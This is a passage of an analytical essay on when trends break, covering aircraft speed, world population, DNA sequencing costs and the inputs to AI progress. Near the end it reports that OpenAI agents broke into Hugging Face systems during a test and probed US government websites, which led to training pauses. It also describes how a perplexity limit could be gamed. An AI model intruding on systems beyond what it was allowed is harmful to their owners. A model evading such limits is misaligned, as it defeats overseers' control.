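By then hardly anyone who could fund a faster piloted aircraft wanted one. Satellites could photograph the same places as the SR-71 without risking a pilot, and the US Air Force first retired the plane in 1990. Militaries had switched to missiles for reaching targets quickly. Airlines were the other possible customers, and in the 1960s American officials expected a market for about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. But Congress stopped funding the American design in 1971, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic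 flight over land because of the noise. Concorde began carrying passengers in January 1976, six months before the SR-71's record. Only two airlines bought it, and both stopped flying it in 2003.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests that a smart engineer could have worked out the top speed of the last engine type, and that a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next one. He names nobody who made either prediction at the time. The engineer's prediction seems plausible, but the economist would have had to foresee spy satellites, anti-noise campaigns and the fuel prices of the 1970s, none of which the people planning supersonic fleets had expected to be decisive.

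Even with unlimited money, the trend in aircraft speed could have continued for only a few more decades. At about 28,000 kilometres an hour, an aircraft is fast enough to orbit the Earth. At the old pace, the 1965 record would have doubled three more times and reached that speed by about 2004.

Air travel kept growing, from about 300 million airline passengers in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019, on aircraft that cruised no faster than the jets of the early 1960s. Manufacturers competed on fuel consumption and cost per seat because airlines would pay for improvements in those. Someone who measured progress in aviation by the airspeed record would have concluded in the 1980s that progress had ended.

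### World population

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They started from the observation that in most species crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food. Humans can communicate and work together, so a larger population may develop better technology and grow faster. The three therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N. When the growth rate is proportional to N, the solution is a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got

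N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical error was about 7%, which is remarkable for three constants and nearly 2,000 years. The precise day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that the paper gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way (Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

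The formula put the population's doubling time at about 33 years in 1960. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that it should have fallen to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. The table compares the formula with United Nations mid-year estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
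| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.93 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.90 |
| 1994 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 |

For more than 30 years, the world's population exceeded what this absurd-looking formula predicted. In 1987, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The historian Alan MacEachern dates the first shortfall to around 1993 in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), but Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* puts the population still ahead of the formula in 1994. The actual and predicted populations were nearly equal at about that time, so a 1% difference between old population estimates can explain the disagreement.

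On 13 November 2026, the world had about 8.33 billion people. That figure is the 8.30 billion that Statistics Times' *World population* gives for 1 July, plus four and a half months of growth. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) estimates slightly fewer, 8.2 billion in July.

The population growth rate began to fall long before the total departed from the predicted curve. It peaked in 1963, at 2.28% a year by Statistics Times' figures, and had fallen below 1% by 2020 (Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*). The peak rate was well above the 1.6% that the formula implied for that year, so the world built up a surplus of people relative to the formula. The formula then implied ever faster growth, reaching 3% a year in 1994. Actual growth that year was about 1.5%, yet the total still matched the prediction almost perfectly.

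Forecasters could have seen the growth rate falling by the mid-1970s, but if they plotted only the total, they could have thought the formula was sound for 30 years after the trend had turned. AI forecasters can also check the gains between successive models as well as the latest score, though gains are noisier than scores and one slow year is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown.

The trend ended because people had fewer children. MacEachern puts the present birth rate at slightly less than half the 1960 rate. Cohen says von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility". Demographers had already watched birth rates fall in Europe and North America as child mortality dropped and incomes rose, and their theory was that other regions would follow. In 1958, two years before the doomsday paper, the United Nations projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000. The hyperbola gave 7.0 billion, and the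 actual number was about 6.2 billion.

Von Foerster did not believe in his doomsday prediction either. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that he meant it partly as a joke at the expense of people who expect the future to follow past data. He wanted society to control its own growth before a shortage of resources did so. Von Foerster's paper noted that a stable population would require the birth rate to fall by about half. The birth rate has since fallen by that much, mostly through the separate decisions of families, although the population is still growing because people live longer and many are young.

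A reader in 1960 could also have worked out that the formula would fail by 2002 at the latest, without knowing anything about contraception or schooling. By that year, it required the population of the whole world to grow at about 4% a year. The fastest-growing countries of the twentieth century reached about that rate, which is close to the most that human biology allows for long.

The hyperbolic curve also fit a shorter period than its inventors thought. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) refitted it with data up to 2023 and plotted 1/N, where N is the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line falling to zero. The line was straight from about 1700 to 2000 and would have reached zero in 2030, but growth before 1700 followed a different and much slower curve. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and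 fossil fuels.

He then replaced the hyperbola with a curve that peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030. This forecast already looks wrong. He started from the World Bank's 8.06 billion for 2023, and the world is adding about 69 million people a year, so the total should have passed his maximum around the end of 2025. The United Nations projects that the population will grow until the 2080s. Adding a term to make the formula fit the slowdown in the data did not enable him to predict how the population would change afterward.

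World economic output, a broader measure of human expansion than population, has grown roughly eightfold since 1960, while population has not quite tripled. But the growth rates of both have fallen since the 1960s.

### The cost of DNA sequencing

The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked how much the large laboratories it funded spent to sequence a genome the size of a human's, which means reading the order of the chemical letters in its DNA. The cost fell by about a third a year for six years, then nearly a thousandfold over the next four.

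| Period | Cost at the start | Cost at the end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | 35% |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,700 | 82% |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,700 | $525 | 22% |

Until 2007 the laboratories used refinements of a method that Frederick Sanger had developed in the 1970s. Their machines read 96 fragments of DNA at once, each in its own thin tube, and costs fell as the laboratories automated the work and used less of the expensive chemicals. The machines that replaced them attached hundreds of thousands of fragments, and later many millions, to a single surface and read them all together. This was far cheaper, even though the fragments were shorter and laboratories therefore had to read every part of the genome more times and rely on computers to piece it together.

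The date of the break partly reflects how the institute compiled its figures. They describe the old machines up to October 2007 and the new ones from January 2008, so a change that took laboratories a few years looks sudden, although the size of the fall is real.

No one could have predicted the sudden drop from the earlier costs alone. The decline had, if anything, slowed slightly after 2004, and a forecaster who fitted a curve in 2007 might have predicted a plateau. Had the 35% trend continued, the cost in October 2011 would have been about $1.3 million, some 170 times the true figure. But anyone following the laboratories knew that a change was coming. The company 454 Life Sciences began selling the first of the new machines in 2005, and in 2007 it used them to read the genome of James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, for a small fraction of the usual cost.

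The institute had also been funding this research. In 2004 it set up grants aimed at a $100,000 genome within about five years and a $1,000 genome within about ten. Sequencing a genome cost $70,000 in October 2009 and about $1,250 in October 2015. These targets were far more accurate than the trend, although many people would have taken them for wishful thinking. That may be partly luck, since funding agencies set many ambitious targets and people mostly remember the ones that researchers met.

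The fast phase also ended, and since 2011 the cost has fallen more slowly than it did before the break. Extrapolating from the four steep years to May 2022 would have given a cost of about a hundredth of a cent per genome. The new method gave laboratories a huge one-time gain, after which they went back to gradually improving an established technology. Reasoning models may have had a similar effect on AI in 2024, but sequencing is only one case, and AI developers could find another new method before the gains from reasoning models run out.

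The recorded cost also covers producing the sequence but leaves out most of the work of interpreting it, which did not become a thousand times cheaper in four years. A hospital's total bill for sequencing patients and interpreting the results would therefore have fallen much less.

### What the curves could have shown

These trends ended for different reasons: a physical limit, a lost economic motive, a change in behaviour and a new method. In each case, some people had relevant evidence before the break was clear from the data.

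| Trend | Earliest sign in the data | Earlier evidence from outside the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Smaller gains after late 2002 | Dennard's warning about leakage, 1974 |
| Airspeed | Only 6% growth from 1965 to 1976 | Congress stops funding a supersonic airliner, 1971 |
| Population | Falling growth rate after 1963 | UN projections based on falling birth rates, 1958 |
| Sequencing cost | None before the new machines | Grants in 2004, first machines on sale in 2005 |

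Population is the only case in which the curve showed that the trend was ending early enough to be useful. Hundreds of millions of families changed their behaviour at different times, so the growth rate fell over decades. Trends that depend on many independent decisions often slow gradually like this, but a trend that depends on a few large buyers can stop after a single vote or board meeting, as American supersonic transport did.

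Intel's top clock speed doubled every 20 months until late 2002, then rose by only 24% over the next two years. The slowdown was therefore visible in the data only about two years before the trend ended. Growth was at its fastest before the slowdown, so fitting an S-curve in 2002 would have put the ceiling far too high or found none at all. Clock speeds also slowed more abruptly than an S-curve does, because designers could ignore the rising heat until chips became too hot to sell, and then had to stop raising clock speeds almost at once.

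A chart of power per square millimetre would have been much more informative than one of clock speed. Power density was rising steeply while clock speeds were still rising, and engineers knew roughly how much heat a fan could remove from a desktop computer. Voltage was also approaching a floor that they could calculate. By December 2006, when AMD's Naffziger told engineers in *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World* (2006) that frequency increases "have leveled off", power was the obvious explanation, and it had been measurable for years. Forecasters who know what a trend uses up should therefore plot that quantity as well as the trend.

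Physical limits and lost motives are harder to separate than the four labels suggest. Enthusiasts have run processors at more than 8 gigahertz by cooling them with liquid nitrogen or helium, so no law of physics stopped Intel at 3.8 gigahertz. Because of leakage, each further gigahertz needed more power and cooling, until customers would not pay for it. Heat made faster aircraft more expensive in much the same way. In both cases physics raised the price, and buyers decided when it was too high. A trend may therefore stop well before it reaches an absolute limit such as orbital speed.

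Extrapolation could not have predicted the new sequencing machines, because a cost chart includes only methods already in use. It also misses most other breaks caused by inventions, whether they speed up a trend or keep it from slowing. Forecasters can look for signs of these breaks in prototypes, research grants and early products, although most prototypes never change a trend.

Knowing what could end a trend also produces false alarms. The industry's Red Brick Wall threatened transistor shrinking in general, and the two kinds of leakage looked similarly serious. Engineers solved leakage through the gate insulator in 2007, and transistors kept getting smaller. They never solved leakage below the threshold voltage, which is why clock speeds stalled. A careful reader of the 2001 roadmap who believed its worst case would have predicted the end of Moore's law by 2005 and been wrong by well over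 a decade.

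## How long the inputs to AI progress can keep growing

Forecasters can check the inputs to AI progress for signs of a slowdown, as they could have checked power density in processors. The main inputs are computing power, money, chips, text and electricity. Most have been growing by a fairly steady factor each year, so we can estimate when each will be limited by something that cannot grow as fast.

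### Training compute and chips

The compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November). Most of this growth came from higher spending. Training costs rose 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar spent on AI chips has lately bought about 1.5 times as much performance as the year before. Together, these would increase training compute about 5.2-fold a year.

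Developers also let training run for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year and accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. On current trends, training runs for the leading models would reach that length around 2027. If run length then stayed fixed and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year.

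The size of data centres is another constraint. The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. Nine months of training on the whole site would therefore provide about 1.4 × 10^28 operations. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, or 1/28 of that. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will need more than nine months on all of Colossus 2 by the summer of 2027.

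Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. A nine-month training run starting there then would provide little more than a third of the compute needed to match the trend in October 2028. Developers could keep up with the trend only by training one model across several sites or by building much larger sites, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

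It isn't clear whether the largest training runs are still following the trend. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which would put them well below Grok 4, although their abilities improved quickly.

OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew even faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The world's stock of AI chips grew more slowly, tripling in 2025.

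OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their computing power faster than the industry as a whole for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Together they had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The computing power of newly sold chips now grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the total stock grew at that rate while the two companies kept quadrupling theirs every year, a 20% share would reach 100% in the spring of 2029. They would have to slow down before then, since other companies want chips too.

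Computing capacity is already in short supply. Epoch reported in May that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% this year. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan to save capacity for existing ones (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

### Spending

Companies will spend on AI chips and data centres at an annual rate of close to $1 trillion in 2026. Epoch puts this at almost 1% of the world's economic output. The large cloud companies that do most of the building are increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and that spending already takes up most of their operating profits.

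Spending is growing 70% a year and performance per dollar 49%, so new computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year, which matches the chip sales. Fourfold growth would require spending to rise 2.7-fold a year. The table starts from $1 trillion in 2027, as Epoch does, and assumes that chips keep improving at their recent rate.

| Year | Spending if new compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Spending if it grows fourfold a year |
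|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2029 | $2.8 trillion | $7.2 trillion |
| 2030 | $4.7 trillion | $19 trillion |
| 2032 | $13 trillion | $140 trillion |

The last figure is larger than the world's annual output, now a little over $100 trillion. Even the slower path would take more than a tenth of today's output by 2032. Epoch concludes that growth at the recent pace is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. In its November figures, Epoch still describes the main trends as apparently "set to continue through 2030", which would require spending well into the trillions of dollars by then.

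Money is the nearest hard limit on how fast compute can grow, and companies could reach it within about four years. Compute would still grow after that, because a company that spends the same amount every year keeps adding chips, and the new ones are better. Epoch sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, only slower growth.

### Text

Developers measure training text in tokens, the fragments that a model predicts. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, one of the largest training sets whose size has been published. Longterm Wiki, citing Epoch, estimates that the stock of high-quality text is about 300 trillion tokens and that it will run out between 2026 and 2032.

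Under the standard recipe for pretraining, a developer with more compute should enlarge the model and the training set by about the same factor. Compute is roughly proportional to the product of their sizes, so the training set grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the training set grows 2.2-fold a year and takes a little over two and a half years to go from 36 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. If developers can train on the same text five times with little loss, they gain another two years.

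This limit is less strict than the limit on money. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can grade, and better methods can extract more from the same text. Cotra and Denain also found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, whereas a severe shortage of text should slow the improvement.

### Electricity

The world generates about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of roughly 3,500 gigawatts. The largest AI data centres are approaching one gigawatt. If the largest site doubled its power every year from that level, it would need all the world's electricity after about 11.8 years. If world output also grew by 3% a year, the site would reach that point only six months later.

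Current plans suggest somewhat slower growth. If Hyperion succeeds Colossus 2 as the largest site by January 2028, the largest site's computing power would grow about 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI's figures imply that computing power per watt improves by about a third each year, so the largest site's electricity use would grow only about 1.6-fold a year. OpenAI's total capacity, spread over many sites, has been tripling each year.

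| Yearly growth from 1 gigawatt | Years to 1% of world electricity | Years to 10% | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 7.6 | 12.5 | 17.4 |
| Twofold | 5.1 | 8.5 | 11.8 |
| Threefold | 3.2 | 5.3 | 7.4 |

No growth rate in the table can last two decades, and political opposition would limit a data centre's growth long before it used a tenth of the world's electricity. But there is room for a lot of growth below that level. Suppose a data centre's power use doubles each year and computing power per watt keeps improving by a third a year. Its computing power then grows 2.7-fold a year and reaches 50 times today's level after four years. The data centre would then draw 16 gigawatts, less than half a percent of the world's electricity.

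If time horizons kept growing in step with compute, as they roughly did from 2019 to 2025, a 50-fold increase in compute would turn a horizon of one working week into one working year. That is longer than the one month in METR's original forecast and the few months that the AI Futures team considered enough for AI to begin seriously improving itself. Electricity could therefore limit AI progress only after it has passed the levels people argue about, although a shortage of money might stop it sooner.

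### The effect of slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to work out what a slowdown in compute would do to the time horizon. Their model begins with the equation

Y = F(A·C)

where Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A measures how efficiently the developer's methods use it. The product A·C is effective compute, and F can be almost any smooth function. It follows that

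growth of Y = ε·(growth of C + growth of A)

ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Growth is measured on a log scale, so halving the growth rate turns a fourfold yearly increase into a twofold one.

A second equation, borrowed from economic models of research, describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments. The constant λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder improvements become as methods get better. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If this ratio rises, methods improve faster, which raises A and lowers the ratio again. The growth rate of A therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that at recent growth rates this adjustment is half complete within months.

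They then assume that training and experiments each use a constant share of a developer's research compute, R. Both grow at the same rate as R, so

growth of Y = ε·(1 + λ/β)·growth of R

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates. If λ/β was fixed, ε must have been constant. If ε stays constant, the horizon's growth rate will be proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would lengthen the horizon's doubling time from seven months to 14.

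If the assumption about ε is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute among models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

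A single slope fitted to all 30 data points, which span about four orders of magnitude of compute, gave an R² of 0.906. The trend levelled off at the highest compute, possibly because Meta had trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the least that could have reached the same loss, R² rose to 0.949. They estimate ε at about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long if methods don't change.

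Two model families are limited evidence, as the paper acknowledges. A curve whose slope falls as compute increases fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and raises the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

The main forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information, which show growth near the historical rate until about 2028 and slower growth afterwards. In this forecast, the horizon at 50% success reaches one month in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer when more of the remaining doublings fall in the slow period. For example, if each doubling takes seven months longer after 2028, a horizon that is three doublings away at that point arrives 21 months late, and one that is six doublings away arrives 42 months late.

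### The compute-only assumption in 2026

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that experiments limit research and that more researchers, human or AI, would not speed it up. They acknowledge that this rules out a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software without extra compute. They defend the assumption as plausible and convenient, but also test what happens if human labour matters too. Using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff grew 1.6-fold a year, they find that halving compute growth would then cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

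The horizon's doubling time has since fallen from seven months to about 3.6. Under strict proportionality, compute growth would have had to rise from fourfold a year to about 15-fold, and it did not. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch expected roughly the same for 2026. METR was confident that compute growth had not caused the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

Growth in research labour does not explain the faster pace either. With the same estimates for OpenAI and fourfold growth in compute, research labour would have to grow nearly 40-fold a year to produce it. AI may have added a lot of labour in 2026, but the horizon began growing faster in 2024, when AI contributed little to research. More likely, reinforcement learning changed how much ability developers got from their compute. The model cannot represent such a change because it treats ε as fixed.

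The forecast dates also look too late. GPT-6 Astra already has a time horizon of about a working week, which is only about two doublings short of a month. Even if the doubling time had risen to 14 months in November 2026, the horizon would reach a month in the spring of 2029, four years earlier than forecast.

Compute kept growing quickly throughout the period, so the slowdown that the model was built for has not yet happened, and none of this shows that compute growth can slow without consequences. The model's reasoning still seems right in direction. If experiments help researchers find better methods, a slowdown in compute should reduce progress by more than the loss of training runs alone would. How much more is very uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress from the same method range from about twofold to 37-fold a year.

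### The cost of running models

Whitfill and colleagues count the compute for training and experiments but leave out the compute for running finished models, which has also grown. Ord wrote in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that in the seven years covered by METR's chart, models had become 4,000 times larger and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. If developers achieved part of the trend by spending more on each task, the trend could stall once that spending became absurdly high.

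Ord proposes tracking a model's hourly cost, which is the cost of having the model attempt a task at its 50% horizon divided by the hours a person would need for that task. If the horizon and the cost per task both triple, the hourly cost stays the same. It rises only if the cost per task grows faster than the horizon.

Ord estimated hourly costs from a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon increases with the budget allowed per task, until it reaches a plateau. At their cheapest, OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour and Grok 4 cost 40 cents, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Near the plateau, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that the trend is partly due to unsustainable spending. He warns that the prices for OpenAI's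 models may be too high because METR estimated them from o1's prices.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. A comment under it suggests checking whether costs double faster than horizons do, and METR's records of individual attempts allow a version of this test. On successful tasks near each model's horizon, the models cost about 3% of what a person would, and this share has not risen from one leading model to the next. If a success counts only when it costs less than 1/32 of the human price, the horizon has still doubled about every three months since 2024.

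The two sides disagree largely because of how Ord's method uses the budget. The budget in the chart is the most a model may spend on any single task. A few successes on very long, expensive tasks raise the 50% horizon, so the budget has to be large enough to cover them. Ord then divides that budget by the horizon, which is much shorter than those tasks. By his method, GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but it solved tasks of that length at a median cost of $1.29.

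The records of individual attempts are better evidence than the budget chart, but they are also biased. Models may succeed mainly on cheap tasks, which makes success look cheaper than it is. Counting failed attempts considerably raises the costs of some reasoning models but doesn't produce a rising trend. The costs are also estimates based on token counts.

This evidence suggests that developers did not rely on unsustainable spending for the recent gains. At $120 an hour, a week of an engineer's time costs $4,800, so AI that costs 3% as much would do the same work for $144. That share could double five times before AI cost about as much as the engineer. However, the figures come from models with time horizons of hours, and the share could be higher for tasks that take a week.

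Prices also fall after a model comes out. Ord has argued that heavy use of compute at run time imposes lasting costs. Epoch AI replies that the price of reaching any given level of ability drops quickly, partly because developers can train smaller models on the output of larger ones. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) supports both points, finding that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models but that the price of any fixed score fell very fast. High running costs might therefore delay the widespread use of a new ability but not prevent it.

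The total cost of running AI models can grow even if each hour of their work is cheap, because more people are giving them longer tasks. The chips that run these tasks are not available for training. OpenAI's freeze on new subscriptions shows that the two uses already compete for chips.

### Deliberate limits

Developers can also choose to use less of these inputs than they have. OpenAI announced a slowdown on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its agents had broken into systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and early evidence suggested that its coming Astra model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused work on its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. Axios described a two-week pause of some reinforcement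 learning.

A second pause followed in September, after OpenAI's agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. It lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as saying it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

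The two pauses add up to about 25 days. Even if all progress had stopped during them, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would have ended up only about 15% shorter, far too little to notice on METR's chart. One company would find it difficult to pause for longer because its competitors keep going. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a voluntary slowdown coordinated with other developers. The US government has not offered to impose a slowdown. According to Condon, President Trump said the country was not going to be "putting on brakes".

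In November, Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, partly to prepare for joint limits on training. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a level they will not pass until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

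OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, loss would enter that window in about two and a half months and leave it in four. At the pre-2026 rate, reaching the window would have taken a year and a half. Developers who want a limit in place before loss enters the window may have only until February.

A limit on loss would restrain progress that comes from using compute more efficiently, which a limit on compute alone would not. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such efficiency, according to a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes in Don't Worry About the Vase. But a common limit would require measuring loss the same way for every model. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token and would make them look closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI employees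 replied that this is easy to correct for.

Cheating on a perplexity limit would be harder to rule out. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its measured loss would be infinite and it would comply with any limit on how low loss can go. An auditor would catch that trick, but subtler ones could be hard to tell from ordinary design choices.

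A limit on pretraining also wouldn't limit the later stages of training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov does not assume, a limit on pretraining would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. The ECI record has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so even at half the pace it would rise by about seven points a year.

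Larsen and colleagues support the proposed limit but prefer other ways of slowing AI progress. They mainly worry that researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit was in force, without using them in large training runs. When the limit ended, or one company broke it, AI could quickly return close to its old trend. A chart of AI progress would then show a plateau followed by a jump, and a forecaster who had taken the plateau for the top of an S-curve would have badly underestimated later progress.

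## Whether the rising line measures what matters

A forecaster can extend the line correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Most people care about log-perplexity or an ECI score only because it might help them predict when AI will be able to do a scientist's job or when it will become dangerous. A chart is useful for that only if its vertical axis closely tracks those things.

### The choice of units

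GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI, and Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166. GPT-5's time horizon on METR's second task suite was about three and a half hours, and GPT-6 Astra's is about a working week, or 11 times as long. So the progress between the same two models looks gradual on a chart of ECI scores and steep on a chart of time horizons.

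The charts are consistent with each other. An eleven-fold increase in the horizon is about three and a half doublings, so each doubling corresponds to between four and five ECI points. The ECI record has been rising by about 14 points a year, which corresponds to the horizon doubling about every four months, close to the 3.6 months reported in November.

The same progress looks like a plateau on another scale. Suppose every minute of human work is one step and a single mistake ruins the task, as in the simple model of failure rates. Four successive models might then look like this.

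| Model | 50% time horizon | Doublings since the first model | Steps done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 hour | 0 | 98.85% |
| Second | 2 hours | 1 | 99.42% |
| Third | 4 hours | 2 | 99.71% |
| Fourth | 8 hours | 3 | 99.86% |

The horizon grows exponentially, the count of doublings rises in a straight line, and the share of correct steps flattens just below 100%. All three measures are accurate, but they matter to different people. A manager who wants to hand over a whole project cares about the horizon, while a programmer who checks every line would hardly notice the difference between the third model and the fourth.

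The claim that AI is improving exponentially depends partly on the chosen scale. Changing the scale doesn't affect the order of the models or the date at which a given curve crosses a given threshold, but fitting a new straight line on the new scale does move that date. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the time horizon grew by a little under three hours a month. At that rate, it would reach one working month in almost four years, whereas if it doubled every 3.6 months, it would get there in about seven months.

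Past data support the second forecast, since linear growth fits past time horizons badly. That is a good reason to extrapolate on a logarithmic axis, but it doesn't show that AI's usefulness or danger doubles whenever the horizon does.

A single number also averages over fields in which models have different strengths. GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the overall index. In Lee's breakdown, Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. Someone choosing a model to write software would do better to ignore the overall ranking.

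### What a minute of human time is worth

The time horizon has an advantage over the ECI, because its unit, an hour of human work, means something outside the test. But multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. As noted in the discussion of ceilings, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two.

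They fitted a flexible curve, the same for every AI, in place of the straight line that METR's formula uses for difficulty. In the fuller of their two versions, a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a human, which family of similar tasks it belongs to, and an effect specific to that task. They repeatedly held back about a fifth of the 79 task families and predicted the results on those. Both versions beat the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy scores.

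If a model's horizon grows from three minutes to 30, the original formula, with the typical slope in METR's data, implies that its success rate on three-minute tasks rises from 50% to 88%. If this range is a flat stretch where difficulty rises only a quarter as fast as the formula assumes, the success rate reaches only 62%. The chart would show a tenfold gain in horizon in both cases.

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, all the methods gave nearly the same curves, so the reanalysis changes the earlier part of the trend line much more than the estimates for recent models.

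Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability without converting it into human time, then rescaled those estimates to compare them with METR's published horizons. Oddly, the estimates matched the published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the corrected time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be an excellent record of general ability on METR's tasks but a less exact record of the length of task a model can do. It would then be more reliable for judging whether models are still improving than for reading a figure such as "40 hours" literally.

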